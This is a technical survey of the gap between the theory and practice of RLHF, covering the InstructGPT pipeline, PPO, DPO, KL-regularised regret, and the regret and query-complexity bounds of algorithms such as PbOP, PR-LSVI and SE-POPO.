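# The gap between the theory and the practice of reinforcement learning from human feedback

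## What is RLHF, and what would a theory of it have to guarantee?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score any response. The language model then trains by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by a numerical reward, until its responses score well. The method suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge. For example, most people can pick the better of two summaries, even though few could write down a formula for a good one.

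Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summarisation. It became widely known through InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2022, and ChatGPT later that year. Meanwhile, theorists were proving bounds on how fast a learner can improve from comparisons alone, but their work had little overlap with practice. The algorithms they had proofs for were too slow to run, and practitioners used one that had no comparable guarantee. This section describes the RLHF pipeline, then states exactly what a proof about it could guarantee.

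### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT recipe in three steps, which later accounts have largely kept. The first step is imitation, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning starts from this fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference policy, the fixed point for measuring how far later training has moved the model. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here it is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

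In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. Most of the responses came from the supervised models, and some came from models trained with reinforcement learning. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. Processing each prompt's comparisons together fixed this. The correlation matters for theory because the usual statistical treatment assumes that each comparison is an independent draw.

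To turn comparisons into scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response y to a prompt x has a true reward r(x, y) and the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred with 50% probability. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward is preferred with 73% probability, and if they differ by 2, with 88%. The reward model's weights are chosen to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

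That formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can never reveal how good the responses are in absolute terms. Training doesn't need this missing information, because Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that two reward functions that differ by such a shift lead to the same best policy.

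Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict labelers' choices by splitting their labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the unseen group 69.6% of the time. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeler's choices about as well as a fellow labeler would have. These figures are for one small team of contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues state that InstructGPT follows the preferences of that team and of OpenAI's researchers rather than any broader notion of human values.

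### The objective and its exact solution

The third step trains the policy against the reward model. Maximising the score alone would be risky, because the reward model has seen only certain kinds of response and may give high scores to odd text that no labeler would like. RLHF therefore charges the policy for departing from the reference policy π₀. The objective for a policy π is

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀),

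where both terms average over prompts and over the responses that π produces. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ would rarely give. The weight β sets the price. Theorists often write η = 1/β instead, so a large η means a weak penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, which is η = 50.

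This objective has an exact solution, which Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, take as the starting point of their analysis:

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(η · r(x, y)) / Z(x).

The best policy takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by an exponential of the reward, and divides by a constant Z(x) so that the total is one. To see why, substitute the formula back into the objective. For a single prompt, any policy π satisfies

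J(π) = (1/η) · log Z(x) − (1/η) · KL(π, π⋆).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is smallest when π equals π⋆. The loss from using π instead of π⋆ is exactly the divergence of π from π⋆, divided by η.

Nobody can use the formula directly on a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. An algorithm has to approximate π⋆ by sampling or avoid computing Z(x).

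### PPO and DPO

InstructGPT used sampling, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for robotics simulations and video games, well before it was used on chatbots. In each cycle of RLHF, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value function, predicts the score still to come at each point of a response. Subtracting this prediction from the actual outcome gives an estimate of the advantage A, which is positive for tokens that turned out better than expected. The update makes those tokens more likely and those that turned out worse than expected less likely.

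Large updates can wreck a policy, so PPO removes the incentive to make them. Let ρ be a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where the clip function holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token with positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured a normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty at all, where zero is the score of a random policy.

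Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both keep the policy being trained close to another policy. Clipping limits each update by comparing the new policy with the one just before it, while the KL penalty applies throughout training and compares the policy with the reference policy.

PPO learns only from responses sampled from the policy. The 2017 paper suggests an optional bonus for keeping the policy's choices spread out, but the algorithm has no step that identifies which untried response would be most informative.

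OpenAI ran this step on about 31,000 prompts with no new human labels. The environment was a contextual bandit, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one response, and receives one reward before the episode ends. The final models also trained on some pretraining text during this step, which reduced a loss of performance on public benchmarks. Theorists leave the term for this extra training out of the objective they study. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that larger GPT-3.

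Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the other route, and it does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The term log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, so the term cancels, and the probability of a human choice becomes a formula whose only unknown is the policy. The policy can then be fitted directly to the comparisons as an ordinary classification problem, with β · log(π/π₀) serving as the reward. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling sentiment and matched or did better than it on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

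DPO is simpler to run, but it still assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and it still aims for the KL-penalised optimum. In its basic form, it also generates no new responses during training, so it depends on the responses already in the comparison dataset.

### What has changed since InstructGPT

PPO is hard to get working on large language models, and Zhao and colleagues list several families of replacements. One family returns to REINFORCE, an older, simpler method that raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. Its best-known descendant is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function and compares each response with others the model wrote for the same prompt. Another family consists of DPO and its relatives, and Meta used DPO for its Llama models. PPO remains the standard point of comparison.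 *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from PPO's 2017 clipped objective and learned value function.

A larger change is in the source of the reward. Chen, Chi and colleagues list RLHF alongside reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards in their monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the latter, a program checks the response, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one. Training for mathematical reasoning relies heavily on such checks. Theory has changed along with practice. Zhao and colleagues analyse a learner that receives a noisy reward directly instead of comparisons, and they cite the rise of reasoning models with right-or-wrong rewards as a reason for this choice.

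When a reliable checker exists, the accuracy of a learned reward model and the cost of human labels are mostly no longer problems. The policy still has to find good responses, and this may well become harder, because a policy that never produces a correct answer gets no signal from a right-or-wrong reward. For qualities that no program can check, such as tact or clarity, the pipeline still uses human comparisons and a reward model.

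### What a theorem could promise

A guarantee for this pipeline might concern the policies used during training, the final policy, the amount of data, the number of human judgements or the computing time. A method can have a good guarantee for one of these and a useless one for another.

Regret is the most common measure. If learning runs for T rounds and the learner uses policy π_t in round t, regret is the sum over rounds of V⋆ − V(π_t), where V(π) is the average true reward of policy π and V⋆ is the highest value any policy can reach. If a bound on regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret grows like the square root of T, then, ignoring constants, the learner loses about 100 units of reward in total over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 0.001 per round over a million rounds.

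Regret suits a system that serves users while it learns, because every poor response along the way counts. A laboratory that trains in private and then releases one model cares more about final-policy error, which is V⋆ − V for the policy it releases. Low regret also leads to low final-policy error. Chen and colleagues show that if the laboratory picks one of the policies used during training at random, its expected error is the total regret divided by the number of rounds. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the expected error is therefore at most ε after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times the data. The converse is false, because a learner can incur enormous regret by trying terrible responses throughout training and still learn enough from them to finish with an excellent policy.

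Sample complexity is the amount of data a learner needs to bring the final policy's error below ε with high probability. Query complexity counts only the rounds in which the learner asks a person for a comparison. The distinction matters because a model can write responses faster than people can judge them. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, contrast the "mere 30K instances" of human feedback used for InstructGPT with the internet-scale text used to train GPT-3. They count each ranking as one instance. Splitting the rankings for the 33,000 prompts into pairs would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before ties are removed, though these would be strongly correlated. A bound on queries is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts rankings or pairs.

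The last requirement is that the algorithm be tractable, which to theorists means that its running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Many algorithms with excellent regret are not tractable. Wu and Sun describe a common design that keeps a list of all policies not yet ruled out and shortens it as evidence arrives. With 100 situations and two possible actions in each, the list starts at 2^100 policies, about 10^30, and a language model has far more situations and actions than that.

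All these measures depend on a true reward function. Theorists assume that this function exists and, usually, that the reward model can represent it (an assumption called realizability). If people's choices do not follow any such function, a regret bound can be mathematically valid without indicating whether users like the model.

### Regret with the penalty counted in

The definition of regret above, like most early theory of RLHF, uses plain reward, which fits the practice badly. The best policy under plain reward always gives the single highest-scoring response, whereas the KL-penalised optimum π⋆ gives some probability to every response that the reference policy might produce. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses KL-regularised regret, the sum over rounds of J(π⋆) − J(π_t), where J is the objective that RLHF maximises, including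 the KL penalty.

A small case shows how far the two measures can disagree. Take one prompt with three possible responses, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Let the reference policy choose among them uniformly and set η = 1. The exact solution weights the responses by e^0, e^1 and e^2, that is 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The average reward of this policy is 0.24 × 1 + 0.67 × 2, or about 1.58. Here it is beside two alternatives, with all losses per round:

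| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective J | Loss of plain reward | KL-regularised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, unchanged | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Best regularised policy | 1.58 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Always the response with reward 2 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.41 |

A learner that has found the best regularised policy has no further KL-regularised regret, but it still gives up about 0.42 of plain reward per round, or about 420 units over a thousand rounds. The policy that always gives the best response gives up no plain reward, but it does worse than the reference policy by the regularised measure. A theorem that guarantees very low KL-regularised regret therefore guarantees that the learner quickly approaches the best regularised policy (the middle row). Whether people want that policy depends on β and the reference policy, both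 of which the theorem takes as given.

In this example, weakening the penalty to InstructGPT's η = 50 closes the gap, because the best regularised policy would then choose the top response almost every time. The penalty can still be large for real responses, because the reference policy spreads its probability over a vast number of them. If it gives an excellent 100-token response a probability of e^(−100), the penalty for always giving that response is 0.02 × 100, or 2 units of reward, even at η = 50.

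Papers also differ in which policies they count toward regret. Each round of preference learning involves two responses, and Wu and Sun count the regret of both policies that produced them. In the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, the second response always comes from the reference policy, and their regret excludes it, as does the per-round regret in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026). In the three-response example, including the reference policy would add 0.31 to the regret in every round, so the average would never fall to zero, however much the learner improved. Excluding it is reasonable if the second response is used only for comparison and no user relies on it. But the two kinds of bound are not directly comparable, both because they count different policies and because only one includes the KL penalty.

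### The complaint of 2023

Wu and Sun wrote in 2023 that the theoretical foundation of RLHF "remains far from satisfactory", and they criticised both theorists and practitioners. The theorists' algorithms had good regret bounds, but nobody could run them, even on problems small enough to write out as a table, so they could not easily guide practice. The practitioners fitted a reward model and ran PPO, but often ignored how accurate the reward model was, whether PPO could explore deeply, and which feedback to collect during training. Exploring deeply means taking a planned series of steps towards an informative situation that step-by-step randomness would almost never reach. Wu and Sun's own contribution was a randomised algorithm with a regret bound and a polynomial running time.

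This criticism is slightly unfair to InstructGPT but correct in substance. Ouyang and colleagues did measure the reward model's accuracy, but on comparisons drawn mostly from the supervised models, whereas the reward model mainly has to score what the policy writes later, after it has moved away from them. They noted that one can collect new comparisons on the current best policy and then retrain the reward model and the policy, but most of their data came from before that point. They also chose prompts for variety rather than for the reward model's uncertainty about them. For exploration, they relied on PPO's randomness and a good starting model.

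Three years later, Chen and colleagues still call ignoring uncertainty about the reward "a major caveat" of the standard framework. Wu and Sun's three questions all concern that uncertainty: how large it is for the responses the trained policy will write, whether the policy ever produces the responses that would reduce it, and which comparisons would reduce it with the least human labour.

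## What do the regret analyses prove?

Theorists were studying learning from comparisons more than a decade before ChatGPT, starting with a problem called the dueling bandit. A learner has a fixed set of options, picks two in each round, and finds out which one won, but never sees a score for either. Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims wrote early papers on this problem in 2009 and 2011. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) mention search engines and recommender systems among its applications. In these systems, a visitor's behaviour can show which of two results they prefer without showing how much they value either. Regret in a dueling bandit counts the loss from both options the learner picks.

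### From single choices to trajectories

In reinforcement learning, each choice also affects which choices come next. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the learner moves between states by taking actions, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. An episode of H steps produces a trajectory, which is the full list of states and actions. In the preference-based version, the learner runs two policies, and a person chooses between the two resulting trajectories. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-in-the-loop* that the dueling bandit is the special case with one state and one step. For a language model, a trajectory is a response, which theorists can treat as a single action or as a series of tokens.

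Pacchiano, Saha and Lee proved one of the first regret bounds for this problem. They describe each trajectory by d known features and assume that its score is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights, and that people choose between trajectories according to the Bradley–Terry model. In each round, the algorithm estimates the weights from past choices and rules out any policy that another beats by more than estimation error could explain. From the rest, it picks the two policies whose difference in score is most uncertain, runs both, and asks for a comparison of the resulting trajectories.

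The proof bounds the regret using u_t, which is that uncertainty for the pair that runs in round t. The best policy stays in the candidate set with high probability. Any other policy in the set can fall short of it only by a multiple of the uncertainty about the two, and no pair in the set is more uncertain than the pair that ran. So the regret in round t is at most a multiple of u_t. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in the direction it tested, and d features give only d independent directions. The sum of u_t² over T rounds therefore stays below roughly d · log T, which keeps the sum of u_t below roughly √(T · d · log T). The error in the estimated weights contributes another factor of √d, along with a constant κ that depends on the Bradley–Terry curve. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, its regret grows roughly as κ · d · √T.

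Chen, Zhong and colleagues extended this to functions that need not be linear, measuring the complexity of a class of functions by its eluder dimension. A new input is α-independent of earlier ones if two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier inputs (the square root of the summed squared differences is at most α) and still differ by at least α on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some α′ ≥ α, every input is α′-independent of those before it. For linear functions of d features, it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. Their algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), also keeps a set of near-optimal policies and runs the most uncertain pair. Its regret grows as √T. In the linear case, they proved that no algorithm's regret can grow more slowly with d or T, apart from logarithmic factors, although their upper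 and lower bounds still differ by a factor of √H.

PbOP's regret is a shortfall in win probability, whereas Pacchiano and colleagues mainly define it as a shortfall in reward. The two measures can favour different policies when outcomes are random. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, give an example in which action A yields a reward of 100 with 1% probability and 0.5 otherwise, while action B always yields 1. A is better on average, at about 1.5. But a person who sees one outcome of each and picks the higher reward will choose B 99% of the time, and under the Bradley–Terry model B still wins about 62% of the time. Zhang and colleagues propose having people compare the average quality of batches of outcomes instead. With batches of 100, A would win about 63% of the time if people could judge the average of 100 outcomes.

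### Why nobody can run these algorithms

Even small problems have too many policies to list, as the earlier count of 2^100 showed. Consider a still smaller process with ten states, two actions, five steps and a fixed starting state. A policy without memory specifies 41 actions (one at the start and ten at each later step), so there are 2^41 such policies, or about 2 trillion. Pacchiano and colleagues and Chen, Zhong and colleagues also allow scores that depend on the whole trajectory, so the best policy may have to depend on everything that has happened. This example has 168,421 possible histories, and the number of policies that can use them has about 50,700 digits.

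Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same 2 trillion memoryless policies, but dynamic programming can find the best one without listing them. It computes the value of each action in each state at the last step, then uses the best values to compute those at the step before, and so on back to the start. The example requires only 82 action values. The method works because the total reward is a sum over steps and the future depends only on the current state.

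The search for the most uncertain pair has neither of these properties. It maximises the length of the difference between two policies' average feature vectors, and the square of that length contains products of different steps. If two steps contribute 3 and 3, the square of their sum is 36, but if they contribute 3 and −3, it is zero. The value of an action at the last step therefore depends on what the policy does at every other step and on what the rival policy does. Wu and Sun write that it is unclear how to carry out this search, since dynamic programming does not apply, but they do not prove that a fast method is impossible.

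Another difficulty is that comparing the total rewards of whole trajectories may not reveal how much each step earned. If a two-step trajectory has a total reward of 1, the steps may have earned 1 and 0, or 0.5 each. Many standard exploration algorithms rely on seeing the reward at each step, so they cannot be used unchanged. Chen, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that PbOP is computationally inefficient, and attribute this to feedback that depends on the whole trajectory.

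### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, avoided much of this trouble by reusing existing algorithms. Their Preference-to-Reward Interface (P2R) uses a person's comparisons to estimate rewards when an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs them. The guarantee holds as long as the algorithm can tolerate small errors in those estimates. The reduction covers people whose choices come from an underlying reward. For more general preferences over trajectories, they adapted an existing method based on maximum likelihood. They concluded that learning from preferences is little or no harder than learning from rewards, although they proved some impossibility results that separate the two.

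P2R learns quickly if the algorithm it uses does. Zhang and colleagues compared published guarantees for small tabular problems with S states and A actions. They listed the same rate for P2R combined with Q-learning, a standard method, as for Q-learning with real rewards. In both cases, the number of episodes needed to find a policy within ε of the best grows as H⁴ · S · A / ε².

Wu and Sun object that this guarantee covers only the final policy, not the regret accumulated during training. The weaker guarantee may be enough for a laboratory that trains in private. The 2023 complaint that nobody could run the algorithms applies only to those with regret bounds, because a tractable approach for final-policy error had appeared a few months earlier.

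### How PR-LSVI works

Wu and Sun's algorithm, Preference-based and Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration (PR-LSVI), explores by adding random noise to its estimates, so it does not need a set of candidate policies. It applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. Tabular problems are a special case, with one feature for each state-action pair.

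The algorithm starts each round by fitting the reward, using the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, as in RLHF reward model training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every local optimum of this problem is also a global optimum, so standard methods solve it quickly.

The algorithm then adds Gaussian noise to the weights, with more noise in directions that past comparisons have not tested. Suppose a robot's motions have two features, speed and smoothness, and that each of 99 past comparisons was between two equally smooth motions that differed by one unit of speed. The noise on the speed weight is then a tenth as large as the noise on the smoothness weight. The amount of noise depends on comparisons of whole trajectories, but the noisy weights can still score a single step, which makes dynamic programming possible again.

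Next, the algorithm works backwards through the steps and estimates the value of each state and action by least squares, again adding noise. If it has little experience of a state and action, the estimate could be far too high, so it substitutes the largest reward that the remaining steps could yield. It then takes the action with the highest noisy value in every state. A distant, unfamiliar state will sometimes get a high value by chance, and because values pass back through all earlier steps, the resulting policy leads towards that state. Independent noise at each step would rarely produce such a route.

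In each round, the new policy generates one trajectory, and its opponent, the greedy policy from the previous round, generates another. Using the previous policy simplifies the regret calculation, because over all rounds the opponents incur essentially the same regret as the new policies. It also makes the opponent independent of the current round's noise, which the proof requires. Wu and Sun also see a practical problem with drawing both trajectories from the same policy, as some earlier work on RLHF did. As that policy became less random, the trajectories would become nearly identical, and comparing them would reveal little.

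Finally, the algorithm decides whether to ask a person to compare the two trajectories. It draws pairs of reward functions from its current noise distribution and measures how much they disagree, on average, about the difference in reward between the trajectories. If the average exceeds a threshold c, a person makes the comparison; otherwise the round has no feedback. In the robot example, when the noise on smoothness has a standard deviation of 1, the average disagreement is about 0.11 for two motions that differ by one unit of speed and about 1.13 for two that differ by one unit of smoothness. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm would skip the first pair and ask a person to compare the second.

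Wu and Sun prove in their Theorem 4.2 that, with high probability,

regret ≤ Õ(c · T · √d + d³ · H^(5/2) · γ · √T + d^(17/2) · H^(11/2) · γ³),

number of comparisons ≤ Õ(d⁴ · γ⁴ / c²).

Õ omits constants and logarithms, and γ = √(κ + B²), where B bounds the size of the true weights. The first term of the regret bound is the regret from skipped comparisons. The second is the usual √T growth. The third does not grow with T, apart from logarithms, but it greatly affects the size of the bound.

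Wu and Sun also give a version for nonlinear models, based on Thompson sampling. It starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and transitions and updates it on the data. In each round it draws one possibility at random and uses the policy that would be best if that possibility were true. The opponent is again the previous policy, and a person compares the two trajectories only if random draws of the reward disagree enough. The regret and query bounds have the same powers of T as in the linear case, but they hold on average over problems drawn from the starting distribution, not in the worst case. The algorithm also needs exact updates of that distribution, which are infeasible for large neural networks. Wu and Sun suggest approximating them by bootstrapping, which here means training several models on resampled data.

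### The trade-off between regret and queries

To see how regret trades off against human labour, set the threshold c to T^(−b), where b lies between 0 and ½. Regret then grows as T^(1−b), and the number of comparisons grows as T^(2b). For a million rounds, with all other factors dropped, this gives:

| b | Regret | Average loss per round | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
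| 1/4 | 32,000 | 0.032 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

Lowering b from ½ to ¼ removes 99.9% of the comparisons and multiplies regret by about 32.

No algorithm can improve on these exponents in the worst case. Sekhari, Sridharan, Sun and Wu proved this in 2023 for dueling bandits in which the options depend on a context, and Wu and Sun restate the result. For every algorithm, there is some problem on which its regret is at least of order √T. If an algorithm guarantees regret of order T^(1−b), then on some problem it must make at least on the order of T^(2b) comparisons.

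An example with two options whose rewards differ by T^(−b), where T is the number of rounds, shows why. A learner that never finds out which option is better may lose T^(−b) in every round, or T^(1−b) in total. Detecting the gap through noisy choices takes about one over the gap squared, or T^(2b), comparisons. With b = ¼ and a million rounds, the gap is 0.032 and the better option wins only 50.8% of the time, so the learner needs at least on the order of a thousand comparisons.

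The matching exponents do not show that the query rule saves labour. In Wu and Sun's setting, where every episode starts from the same state, a cruder schedule achieves the same exponents. Suppose the learner requests a comparison in each of the first 1,000 rounds of a million, then stops and uses one of the policies from those rounds, picked at random. If regret grows as √T, the first 1,000 rounds add about 32 in total, or 0.032 each on average. The remaining rounds also add about 0.032 each, for a total of about 32,000. This schedule matches the query rule's regret and number of comparisons without testing for uncertainty. Selecting queries may still save a constant factor, or save more on easy problems, but experiments would have to show that.

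Worst-case bounds also overstate regret on problems where one action is clearly best. Zhang and colleagues designed a tabular algorithm, BSAD, that fits no reward model. It starts at the last step, tests actions against one another until each state has a clear winner, and then moves back a step. The number of episodes it needs depends on how clearly the best action wins, and the regret of a variant grows only logarithmically with T. This doesn't contradict the √T lower bound, which comes from problems where the best action's advantage shrinks as T grows, whereas the logarithmic result holds for a fixed problem. However, Zhang and colleagues assume a person who always picks the batch with the higher average reward.

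### How large is the bound?

A regret bound is useful only if it falls below the regret that a learner could have without learning anything. The constant κ is one obstacle. It is the largest value of 1/σ′(z) over the possible reward differences z, where σ′ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, the difference between two trajectories can be as large as H, so

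κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H).

This is about 5 at H = 1, about 150 at H = 5, and about 22,000 at H = 10.

κ can also be written as 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that people prefer the best possible trajectory to the worst. At H = 1, p is 73%, so people would prefer the worst trajectory to the best more than a quarter of the time. If people prefer a correct answer to gibberish 99.9% of the time, κ is about 1,000. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help, because under the Bradley–Terry model a smaller range of rewards means weaker preferences.

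The number of features is a larger obstacle. With d = 100, H = 1 and B = 1, γ is about 2.5 and the third term of the regret bound is 10^17 × 15, or about 1.5 × 10^18. That term alone would average less than 0.1 per round only after about 10^19 rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret at H = 1 can never exceed 2 per round, so the bound is weaker than this trivial limit until about 10^18 rounds have passed. A problem with 100 features is also small, equivalent to a table of 20 situations with five actions each. Even for that table, B = 1 is a favorable assumption, because if all 100 rewards were close to 1, B would be 10 and the term would be about 70 times larger.

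Other guarantees for problems of about this size are far smaller:

| Guarantee | Growth at H = 1 | Rounds for an average error of 0.1 | Known to run in polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2R with Q-learning, tabular | S · A / ε² | 10^4 | Yes |
| PbOP, linear preferences | d · √T | 10^6 | No |
| PR-LSVI, second term | d³ · γ · √T | 6 × 10^14 | Yes |
| PR-LSVI, third term | d^(17/2) · γ³ | 10^19 | Yes |

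The comparison is rough because PbOP's error is in win probability, and the entry for P2R is for the final policy and has no factor for the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. But differences this large suggest that most of the 10^19 comes from the method of proof rather than from the difficulty of learning from comparisons. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H "can be loose" and leave improvements to future work. The problem is also common in the rest of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues note in their monograph that many results were sharp only above an enormous number of samples, and that complete answers still exist only for relatively basic settings.

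PR-LSVI's polynomial running time does not make it usable on a language model either. That time grows with the number of actions, because the algorithm has to find the best action in each state. If a whole response is one action, there are far too many actions to check. If each token is an action, there are only about 50,000, but H is then the length of the response. With rewards of up to 1 per token, κ for a 100-token response is about e^100, or 10^43.

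The theorem proves that an algorithm can have low regret and run fast in this setting, and it shows how regret and the number of queries scale with T. We can't use it to predict how many comparisons a real system would need.

### Removing the exponential

κ grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and for some time it was unclear whether any algorithm could avoid this. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, report that all earlier bounds for online RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model had the same exponential factor, and that earlier researchers had conjectured that it might be unavoidable. Sun is one of the authors. They study a single prompt and response, so R_max, the range of possible rewards, takes the place of H.

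They trace the problem to comparisons with weak responses. If two good responses have rewards of 10 and 9, and each is compared with a poor response with reward 0, the first loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 8,100. People would have to make tens of thousands of these comparisons to tell the two good responses apart. If they compared the two directly, they would prefer the better one 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would usually be enough. Yet many algorithms take the second response from the reference policy, whose responses become weaker relative to the trained policy's as training succeeds. The greedy-sampling algorithm of Wu and colleagues does this too, although its bound concerns the KL-regularised objective.

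The SE-POPO algorithm replaces the opponent in stages. In each stage, the learner tries to maximise its probability of beating a fixed opponent, with a bonus for policies that might have a high win rate. The learner's policy then becomes the opponent for the next stage. The bonus is based on win probability, whereas earlier methods of this kind gave a bonus for uncertain reward.

The stages work because even a rough result against a weak opponent is progress. Suppose the opponent's reward is 0, and the best response has a reward of 10 and wins 99.995% of the time. A learner whose win rate is within 10 percentage points of that wins at least about 90% of the time, so its reward must be at least about 2.2 higher than the opponent's. The learner doesn't have to measure any rare events to achieve this. It then becomes the opponent for the next stage. After five stages, the opponent is within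 one unit of the best response. An error in win probability then corresponds to a reward error only a few times larger, compared with about 22,000 times larger at the start. In general, the number of stages is R_max, rounded up.

The resulting guarantee is that SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best after about

d · R_max⁷ · log(N) / ε²

samples, where N is the number of reward functions under consideration. No exponential remains, but R_max⁷ is also large. At a range of 10 it is 10 million, compared with 22,000 for e^10. Ignoring all other factors, the new bound beats one that contains e^(R_max) only when the range exceeds about 21, at which point people would choose the worst response over the best about once in two billion comparisons. Some older bounds contain the square of the exponential, including the one for Wu and Sun's Thompson-sampling algorithm, and the new bound beats those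 from a range of about 7. The result settles a question of principle, and for moderate ranges it may not give a smaller number.

The main theorem also depends on a strong assumption, that the probability of each human choice is a linear function of d known features of the two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is more natural to assume that the reward is linear, which makes the probability a curved function of the features. Chen, Zhong and colleagues' bound on the eluder dimension in that case contains the square of the ratio between the curve's steepest and shallowest slopes, and this ratio is exponential in the range of rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues extend their theorem beyond linear probabilities by using a more general measure of complexity. If that measure also grows exponentially when the probability is curved, the extended bound would still contain an exponential factor.

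The argument about weak opponents has some experimental support. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with repeated rounds of DPO, using a reward model in place of human judges. After the third round, the model beat its starting version 91.2% of the time when both training responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model. They report a much larger difference in average reward, though their table appears to swap the third-round entries.

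On held-out prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, only slightly above the 72.4% for ordinary repeated DPO and the 73.0% for XPO, an earlier method with an exploration bonus. Those experiments used a simplified bonus, because the full version requires fresh responses during every update and was too slow to run. The regret bound within each stage still holds for the simplified version if β is small enough, but with a larger constant in the KL term.

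## How can a reward model with low error still produce a bad policy?

An algorithm with a regret bound keeps collecting comparisons as it learns, so when it acts on a wrong estimate, it gets data that correct the estimate. The InstructGPT pipeline mostly lacks this correction because its reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons. Measuring the reward model's accuracy, which Wu and Sun accused practitioners of neglecting, does not make up for the missing correction. A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on the kind of responses that people compared and still give its highest score to a worthless response.

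### What comparisons can identify

Suppose that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that a laboratory can collect unlimited comparisons of responses A and B. It will learn the exact probability p that people prefer A, which determines the difference in reward:

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Human comparisons can show how much better one response is than another only because people are inconsistent. If everyone always chose the better response, the comparisons would show only how the responses rank.

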